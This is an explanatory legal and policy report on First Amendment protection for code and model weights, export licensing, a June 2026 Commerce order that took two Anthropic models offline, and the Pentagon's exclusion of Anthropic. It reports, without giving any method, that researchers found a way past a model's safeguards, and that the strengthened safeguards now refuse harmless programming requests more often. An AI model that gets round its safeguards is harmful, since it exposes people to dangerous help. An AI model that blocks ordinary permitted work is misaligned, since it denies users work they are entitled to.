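Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented, thought that exporting encryption code was mostly conduct, because nearly everyone who receives it wants to use it rather than discuss it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated his own rights as an academic, but would not have struck them down for everyone. He cited the exemption for printed code as evidence that the government was not trying to suppress ideas. That is a good point, but the exemption also weakened the security argument, because a foreign spy could type in four pages from a book.

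On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000, the government loosened its rules to let people post freely available encryption source code if they notified officials, and the rehearing never took place. The withdrawn opinion binds no court, though people often cite *Bernstein* as having established that code is speech.

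In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a ruling that still stands, the Sixth Circuit (the federal appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can.

The court added that what the code does still matters when judges decide whether a regulation is justified. It said national security can outweigh free speech, but the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it. It then sent the case back to the lower court to consider the loosened rules, so it never decided whether the licence requirement was constitutional.

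### Regulating what code does

A year later, in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001), another appeals court, the Second Circuit, accepted that code is speech but still upheld a ban on posting one program. Eric Corley, who ran a magazine for hackers, had published an article about DeCSS, a program that removes the copy protection from DVDs, and posted the program with it. Eight film studios sued under a federal law against distributing tools that break copy protection, and won an order that barred him from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it.

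The Second Circuit, which covers New York, thought that even object code can be speech, because some programmers can read it. But the law applied to DeCSS only because the program could unlock a DVD. The court compared the law to a ban on skeleton keys, which would be valid even if some of the keys had slogans on them.

Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule that restricts speech regardless of its content. The government must show a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the rule must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The judges found that the order against Corley met this test, even though hundreds of other websites had also posted DeCSS. They stressed that a program, unlike a recipe, can take effect anywhere in the world after one click, without anyone having to read and follow its instructions.

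In February 2026, the Third Circuit set a stricter condition for treating code as speech in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Defense Distributed publishes computer files that let people make guns with a 3D printer. New Jersey had made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state without a licence to manufacture guns. The court held that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Whether a particular file is covered depends on the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, how people use the code and what it communicates to them.

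The judges also rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music, since a score has no purely functional use. They did not decide whether the gun files are speech, because the company had not explained what each type of file does and had declined a chance to do so.

### Why a licence is harder to defend than a penalty

Suppose a laboratory writes ten papers a year, and the government has good reason to object to one. If the law punishes harmful publication afterwards, the laboratory can publish the nine harmless papers immediately, and the government has to prove its case about the tenth. If every paper needs a licence that takes 90 days, the ten papers are delayed by a total of 900 days. The licensing official loses nothing by waiting, and the public may never learn what the government suppressed.

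Courts therefore presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court required three safeguards. The restraint must last only a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review it quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove that the speech is unprotected. The encryption rules failed because the president had no deadline to decide and applicants had no access to a court.

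A licence can be harder to defend than a complete ban. In a 1988 case about newspaper boxes on city pavements, the Supreme Court said that even if a city could ban a way of distributing speech altogether, it could not let an official decide at will who may use it. A mayor with that power could favour friendly newspapers over hostile ones, whereas a ban treats them all alike.

Punishing people after they publish may come too late to prevent harm. The government argued this in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the technical details. He believed this was the first order of its kind in American history.

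The magazine said the information in its article was already public, but Warren found ideas there that he couldn't find elsewhere. He relied partly on the physicist Hans Bethe, who thought that nobody outside the government's weapons programmes knew the design in the article. Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article might help a medium-sized country get one sooner, at a time when only five countries had them.

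The case also differed from the Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court in 1971 let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. That history described events at least three years old, and no specific statute banned its publication, whereas the Atomic Energy Act banned disclosing bomb designs to help another country.

Warren decided the case on what he called the "disparity of risk": an error in silencing the magazine could be corrected later, but an error in letting it publish might lead to nuclear war. This reasoning is persuasive when experts can identify the specific information that makes the disaster more likely. Without that condition, it would justify almost any censorship, because even a tiny chance of an enormous disaster can seem to outweigh one magazine's rights.

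No higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the government gave up after others published the secret, and the article appeared that November. The order delayed it by about eight months.

### The argument that weights are speech

Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, makes the fullest case for protecting model weights in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). The argument starts from the difference between instructions and data. Paradis argues that the algorithms that run a language model are instructions, which the government can regulate fairly freely, but that the weights are data representing an enormous collection of human writing, which is speech in the fullest sense.

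People also choose the writing that a language model is trained on. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated selecting and arranging other people's speech as expression, even when a company uses algorithms to do it. Paradis argues that a developer who selects training data makes the same kind of choice, and that laws on the size, development or distribution of language models should therefore face strict scrutiny.

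Paradis argues that model weights can be protected speech even though nobody can read them. Nobody can read the pits on a CD or the numbers in an image file either, yet the First Amendment protects the song and the picture. It also protects instrumental music, although a melody doesn't state an idea.

His best example is China, where officials check whether models express approved political views and developers filter their training data accordingly. If weights were just machine parts, an American government could apparently do the same without raising a free-speech problem.

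The argument covers only language models, not models trained on protein structures, for example. Regulation would still be possible, because laws can survive strict scrutiny when national security is at stake, and the government could target dangerous uses.

### The argument that weights are functional objects

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights function mainly as instructions to a machine. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but even an expert looking at a model's weights sees only a very long list of numbers. Bernstein's code fit on four pages, while a model with 70 billion weights, printed at 1,000 numbers a page, would fill 70 million pages.

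Model weights aren't speech just because someone could learn from them. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to give someone the padlock. Padlocks still aren't speech, and neither is robbing a bank, even if onlookers learn how to rob one by watching.

Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. If someone released weights to protest AI regulation, the First Amendment would apply, though the government could still win under a test like the one in *Corley*. People may also have a right to use AI models, just as the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. But most people use models through the cloud and don't need the weights.

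Rozenshtein probably has the better argument about an ordinary release, because most people who download weights want to run them. The comparison with a CD is also weaker than it looks, because a CD player reproduces the song the musician recorded, while a language model produces answers its developer never wrote and may not want.

Paradis has the better argument about laws that regulate the opinions in a model's output. If a state refused to let a company release a model because its output criticised the governor, calling the weights functional would ignore the fact that the state was suppressing criticism. A limit based on computing power has nothing to do with opinions. A rule against models that can produce instructions for making a pathogen falls in between, because it is meant to prevent an attack but applies according to the information in the model's output.

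Some releases would also qualify as speech more easily than others. Researchers study weights to learn how models represent ideas, and a laboratory might publish a small model so that others can check its findings. Under the Third Circuit's approach, that research use would count in the laboratory's favour. A company that releases a model for customers to build into their products would have a weaker claim.

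### How a licence requirement would fare

A developer can share its work in at least four ways, and a licence requirement would raise a different problem for each.

| Act | What people receive | Would a licence requirement survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a paper | Ideas in words and equations | Almost certainly not, except perhaps for a danger like the one in *Progressive* |
| Releasing source code | Text that programmers can read and computers can run after translation | Doubtful for research code, more likely for code that people only run |
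| Releasing weights | Numbers that computers run and a few researchers study | Depends on whether courts treat weights as speech |
| Selling access | Answers from a model that stays on the developer's computers | More likely, since the developer publishes nothing, but customers might claim a right to use the model |

The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models concerned access to the models. Restricting access affects users more directly than restricting weights, because it removes the alternative that Rozenshtein relies on, which is using a model without having its weights.

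Suppose Congress required a licence before a developer could publish the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If courts fully accepted Paradis's view, the law would face strict scrutiny as well as the presumption against prior restraints. Preventing a pandemic is clearly a compelling interest, but the law would not be narrowly tailored, because it would cover many harmless models and miss small dangerous ones. The government would do better to go to court to block the release of one model, using test results that show it could help someone build a weapon. That case would be more like *Progressive*, and a judge could decide it within weeks.

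If courts accepted Rozenshtein's view, the First Amendment would seldom apply. Developers could still argue that the agency had exceeded the powers Congress gave it or had denied them a fair hearing, but their case would be much weaker.

Courts could also follow *Corley* and treat weights as partly speech while judging the rule by its effect on what models can do. The rule would then face only intermediate scrutiny. The government would have a good chance of meeting that standard, because weights spread as easily as DeCSS did and a developer can't recall them after someone discovers a dangerous ability. Still, an official who could refuse a licence for any reason would have the kind of discretion that the Supreme Court rejected in the newspaper-box case.

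Legislators could reduce that risk by writing a clear standard and a deadline. For example, the law could let a developer publish after 30 days unless the agency identified a specific danger, and let the developer appeal to a judge immediately. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court said that a park permit scheme that ignores the content of speech needs clear standards and court review, but not all of *Freedman*'s safeguards. The law would be safer still if it made the agency go to court to block a release, as *Freedman* requires of a film censor.

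### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government has tried once to restrict exports of model weights with a general rule. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added weights to the export rules alongside new limits on advanced chips. The control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold the state safety laws later used. It covered only "closed" weights, which a developer keeps to itself, and exempted openly published ones.

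The Diffusion Rule's exemption for published model weights avoided most of the problem in *Bernstein*. Export rules generally don't cover published software, but in the 1990s the government denied that exception to encryption programs, so a professor needed a licence to post code on a website. Under the Diffusion Rule, a developer would have needed a licence to send secret weights to certain foreign countries, but not to publish them. Sending secret weights to a foreign data centre looks much more like exporting a product than publishing an idea.

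The rule also left a gap, because a foreign government that couldn't get a licensed copy of a closed model could download any open one, however powerful. Few companies would give away a model that cost $100 million to train just to avoid applying for a licence. But the rule would not have stopped a developer that wanted to publish a dangerous model for other reasons.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Just before that deadline, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. So there is no record of what complying with the control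 on weights would have cost, and no court ruled on whether the control was constitutional.

### What the Supreme Court could change

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. A challenge by a developer in California would probably reach the Ninth Circuit, where judges could draw on the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion but would not have to follow it.

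The gun-file case could give them more guidance. In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" or only code with additional signs of expression. It argues that the Third Circuit's answer conflicts with those of other appeals courts.

New Jersey at first declined to respond, but the Court asked it to, which usually means at least one justice is interested. The docket for the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that the state filed its opposition on 25 November. As of 2 December, the Court had not decided whether to take the case. It could still refuse, especially since the company never explained what its files do.

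If the Court took the case and ruled for the company, people who publish source code would benefit most. A developer releasing model weights would still have to persuade a judge that a list of 70 billion numbers communicates something to the people who download it.

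## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off worldwide that night. The department used export powers older than the January 2025 Diffusion Rule, whose control on model weights developers never had to obey. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

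### Eighteen days offline

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that use it to defend important software. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited, but did not require, developers to show the government powerful models before release.

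On 11 June, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told senior officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said officials phoned at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, but Anthropic left them up.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. The order covered every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign staff, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access to both models, while keeping its older models available.

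Access came back in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The approved list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back online the next day.

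In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Lutnick may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes more detailed promises. The company will give officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and let them test the safeguards before release. It will also report serious misuse to the government quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

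### What each side says happened

Officials had good reason to worry about the models' hacking abilities, which Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for general release without safeguards. They say they spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade the company to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that it refused. One official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours" to cooperate, as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

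Trust between the administration and Anthropic was already low. Herrera and Nolan report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. News reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

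Anthropic says it had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. Sources close to the company say the first call on 12 June gave no details of the threat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that they never refused to fix anything. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding narrow and said other public models could do what the report described. It said it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the American and British governments and outside experts. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so a rule that recalled a model over one narrow failure would stop nearly every new release.

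Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and that the company hadn't done so when the letter came. They disagree about what the officials told the company and how serious the problem was. The public evidence on seriousness favours Anthropic, which published the results of running the same tests on other models. The security executive Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. But Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, and the government may have had evidence it couldn't publish. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

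Some critics suspected a different motive for the order, because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic a few months earlier after a dispute over contract terms. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, denied that the two were connected. An official told Axios that other companies' models had not reached Mythos's level, which would explain why only Anthropic got a letter.

### How an is-informed letter works

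The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Normally, the department publishes a list of controlled items, so an exporter can look up whether it needs a licence. The department can also privately notify one company, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, with no public comment.

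Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to certain Chinese customers, often before it published a general rule. Speed and secrecy make sense there because a customer given advance notice could stock up before the restriction took effect.

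The letter to Anthropic cited two provisions:

- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act lets it impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

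Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the letter required a licence for every foreign person in every country, including programmers in Canada, and the law firm found no precedent for using that worry to justify a requirement that broad.

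The second provision fits a worldwide control better, but the law also requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had taken these steps. Kessler later said that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law didn't require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences, so the government consults more widely before licensing an export than it did before creating this control.

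### Does answering a prompt release technology?

If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person who is also in the country, the regulations treat the release as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a German engineer on a work visa opens a controlled chip design at the company's California office, the company has exported the design to Germany under the regulations. The rule exists because the engineer could remember or copy the design and take it home. It does not apply to American permanent residents.

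Model weights fit this rule fairly well, because an employee who can copy them can take the whole model. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that even a control limited to the weights could lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

Ordinary customers never receive the weights, though. They send a prompt to Anthropic's computers and get an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the model. The department said in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. It had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use cloud software remotely is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and cloud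 companies have relied on them for years.

The government could answer with two theories.

The first relies on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. If a rival can reproduce much of a model by asking it enough questions, giving the rival access arguably hands over the technology piece by piece. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that this concerned the White House.

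The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that the rules treat a similar case differently. Giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export, but those users don't receive Anthropic's object code either. Distillation also takes an enormous number of prompts, so a limit on heavy use would have dealt with it without cutting off someone who wanted help with one contract.

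The second theory, which Rozenshtein raised, treats a model's answers as technology. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, its answer might qualify, and sending the answer to a user would clearly release it.

This avoids the question of whether access is a release, but it covers only a tiny share of what the models produce. The letter named the models, not particular answers, and didn't specify which controlled items the answers could help build. To justify blocking every foreign user, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the few dangerous answers, a disputed claim on which its security case also depends.

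Anthropic may also have trouble defending itself with the exemption for published software, which the *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests might cover models with so many users. If answering prompts doesn't release the model, it is hard to see how it publishes the model.

The department probably had authority over the weights, an arguable claim over some answers and a weak one over everyday use. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge would not have to accept the department's new reading of "release", although judges still tend to defer to the government's assessment of how dangerous something is. Rozenshtein, writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the order had a plausible legal framework. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts might treat a model as protected speech. Courts have not yet settled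 that question for model weights.

### A lawsuit that ended before a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose customer of Anthropic that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because competitors would pull ahead while it waited. Legion argued that the order went beyond the export statute and that the models were "informational materials", which a separate law on emergency economic powers protects from some controls.

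Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court ruled on any of the arguments, so the department can use the same reading of the law again.

That could easily happen with other short orders. This order lasted 18 days, and a court may take months to decide a case. The export statute also exempts the department from most ordinary judicial review of agency decisions, so a challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

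Anthropic was the obvious company to challenge the order in court, but it chose to negotiate. A developer that expects to need the same officials' goodwill for its next model has a strong reason not to sue. Software vendors gave a similar reason for their silence about the encryption rules in the 1990s.

### What the shutdown cost

Some losses are well documented. Anthropic withdrew a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, including Americans whom the order didn't cover. Its foreign employees lost access to the company's best models for two weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, lost access while it was evaluating them. The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but it also interrupted defensive work, because foreign organisations that had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems had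 to stop.

Customers had to do compliance work too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool that might call the two models, reroute those calls, work out which foreign employees had access and record what they had done. A firm could have used Fable 5 without knowing if its software automatically switched to the newest model.

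Fable 5's stricter safeguards have remained in place since the order ended. Before the shutdown, the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, sometimes over harmless requests. Anthropic says the improved version blocks the reported bypass in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

Anthropic hasn't published its lost revenue. Sales of Fable 5 before the order would overstate the loss, because customers could switch to Anthropic's older models. For example, if Fable 5 had earned $10 million a day, it would have earned $180 million over the eighteen days it was offline. If customers had moved two-thirds of that spending to the older models, Anthropic would have lost $60 million.

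The larger costs that commentators described are predictions. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might delay its next model for fear of a similar order, and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. During the ban, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that in a bad outcome Anthropic would be valued at about $627 billion 90 days later. It raised that estimate to about $720 billion once the government lifted the ban, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These figures come from a model of what investors might think, so they don't measure what the order cost.

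Allied governments reacted immediately. European lawmakers called the order proof that Washington had a "kill switch", and Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology can be "unplugged overnight". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* contrasts the order with a presidential memorandum from a week earlier, which said that no company should be able to cut off an AI system that American forces depend on. With the order, the US government made a company do something similar to US allies. It isn't yet known whether the allies' anger will lead them to buy less American AI.

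The process itself also did harm, because other developers couldn't learn from it what they must do to avoid the same treatment. The government gave Anthropic hours of notice at most and published no standard for how strong safeguards must be. The letter didn't give specific details of the concern, and Anthropic had no independent body to appeal to except a court. In an emergency the government can act first and hold a hearing later, but here private negotiations replaced the hearing.

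### What export controls have cost American firms before

Economists have much better evidence on earlier export controls. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined what happened to American suppliers when the Commerce Department put their Chinese customers on its restricted lists. The study matched a hand-collected list of 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes with data on who supplies whom.

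To estimate the immediate loss, they tracked the suppliers' share prices from 10 days before each announcement to 20 days after it, then subtracted the movement a standard model of the stock market would predict. Across 250 announcements between 2010 and 2022, affected suppliers lost 2.5 percent of their value, or $857 million for the average company. The 156 affected suppliers lost about $130 billion in total.

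A falling share price reflects investors' expectations, which can be wrong, so the researchers also compared affected suppliers with other American exporters to China in the same industry and size group, from three years before the controls to three years after. Revenue, profits and employment fell at the affected suppliers, and banks became less willing to lend to them. Their investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly.

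The controls stopped sales to the listed customers, as the government intended. But suppliers also ended 50 to 75 percent more of their relationships with Chinese customers that weren't on the lists, probably because they feared those customers would resell the goods or be listed next. The suppliers found no replacement customers at home or in allied countries within three years. The listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers and bought more from foreign ones.

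Anthropic's shutdown shows the same pattern on a larger scale. A company that can't easily tell permitted customers from forbidden ones, and faces heavy penalties for a mistake, will cut off both. Estimates of an export control's cost that count only the forbidden customers therefore tend to be too low.

Later studies found similar effects. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (Basker and Kamal, 2026) used US Census Bureau data to study the 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia. Affected companies also exported less of other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) found that US controls on semiconductor exports to China reduced US chip exports, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose.

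The largest figure in this debate is for a hypothetical complete break with China. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank that wants fewer chip controls, estimated that American companies would lose about $77 billion in semiconductor sales in the first year after such a break. Existing controls are much narrower.

None of these studies estimates the value of the security the controls provided. If a control keeps a rival's military from getting better weapons, $130 billion may be a reasonable price, but it is less reasonable if the rival can buy an equivalent elsewhere. Similarly, the order against Fable 5 would have prevented little harm if, as Anthropic says, attackers could get the same help from other public models.

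### When does a request become coercion?

The government also influenced a release without issuing any known order. On 26 June, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would first offer its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It described this as a short-term step towards a wider release within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

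There is a good case for informal requests. Officials can make them quickly and adjust them as they learn more, and the company can propose something better. Asking before a launch also avoids cutting off customers who already depend on a model. But a company may obey a request only because it fears what will happen if it refuses, and then the government gets the effect of an order without having to show that it has the power to issue one.

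The Supreme Court considered this problem in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, New York's top financial regulator, urged insurers to reconsider doing business with the NRA, a gun-rights group. The NRA said she also privately offered to be lenient about one insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use their power over a company to coerce it into punishing or suppressing someone's speech.

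To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at what the official said and how, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

Some of the facts would help OpenAI. The Commerce Department clearly had power over it and had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier. After that order, a person familiar with the matter told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. But he said this after the request was made, and because the request isn't public, outsiders can't tell whether it contained a threat.

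OpenAI would also have to show that the government was suppressing speech. In *Vullo*, the NRA's insurers faced pressure because of the NRA's political views, while the GPT-5.6 request apparently concerned security. Even if a court treated releasing a model as speech, it might see a short pause for testing as a safety measure. If the court didn't treat the release as speech, *Vullo* wouldn't help. OpenAI could then refuse, wait for a formal order and argue that the department lacked authority to issue it, but few companies would risk a shutdown to test that argument.

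### Alternatives to private letters

The executive order of 2 June offers one alternative. Developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on which trusted partners will receive it first. This is much less burdensome than recalling a model that people already use. But Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before it launched Fable 5, and three days after the launch officials wanted the model withdrawn anyway. Early access is of limited use unless both sides agree on what counts as a failure.

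Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are drafting a scale to rate ways past a model's safeguards by how much each adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. The government could use such a scale to decide when to act, but officials would need to test the ratings themselves because companies have an interest in setting a high threshold for action.

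Congress could also create a licensing system for frontier models. Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the government should have the power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a process. A good statute would require officials to explain the danger in writing and let the developer appeal quickly to an independent judge. It could allow an emergency shutdown without a hearing, but only for a few days.

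Requiring a licence might delay more models than occasional emergency orders do. If ten frontier models a year each waited 30 days for approval, the total delay would be 300 days, compared with at most 36 days combined for Anthropic's two models in June. The government would avoid much of that delay if it tested models while developers were still testing them. Under a licensing system, developers would also know the rules in advance, and customers could rely on a licensed model staying available.

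The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Critics of the June order cite it as evidence that the department doesn't have this power yet. That is a reasonable inference but not proof, since Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power an agency already has.

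The Act would remove much of the doubt about whether answering a prompt can be an export, but the department would still need to decide which models to control. Mayer Brown suggests publishing technical thresholds under the export rules' existing temporary category for new technologies, so that every developer would know whether its models are controlled. Without a published threshold, the Act could help the department defend its next private letter in court while leaving developers no better able to predict it.

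## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic: security power and retaliation

Three months before the June export order, the Trump administration acted against Anthropic on security grounds. It stopped buying from the company, told military contractors to stop dealing with it and labelled it a supply chain risk. A customer can normally drop a supplier for almost any reason. Two courts disagreed about whether the government had gone further and punished Anthropic for criticising it.

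### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military work ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the Pentagon long accepted these limits. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

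That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself. It also argued that Congress had written surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance could do, so a use could be lawful just because the law was out of date.

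The Pentagon thought that the government should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should not have a veto. It also worried that a commander under missile attack couldn't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

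On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

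### Three measures and their cost

| Measure | What it did | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's order, 27 February | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products for good, with six months for agencies like the Pentagon to phase them out | Blocked since 26 March |
| Hegseth's order, 27 February | Barred any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic | Blocked since 26 March |
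| Supply chain risk designation, 3 March | Shut Anthropic out of sensitive military systems, as a contractor or subcontractor | Blocked under one law, in force under another |

Agencies quickly obeyed the president's order. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, took Claude off its AI platform the same day, and the Treasury and the State Department moved within days to stop using Claude.

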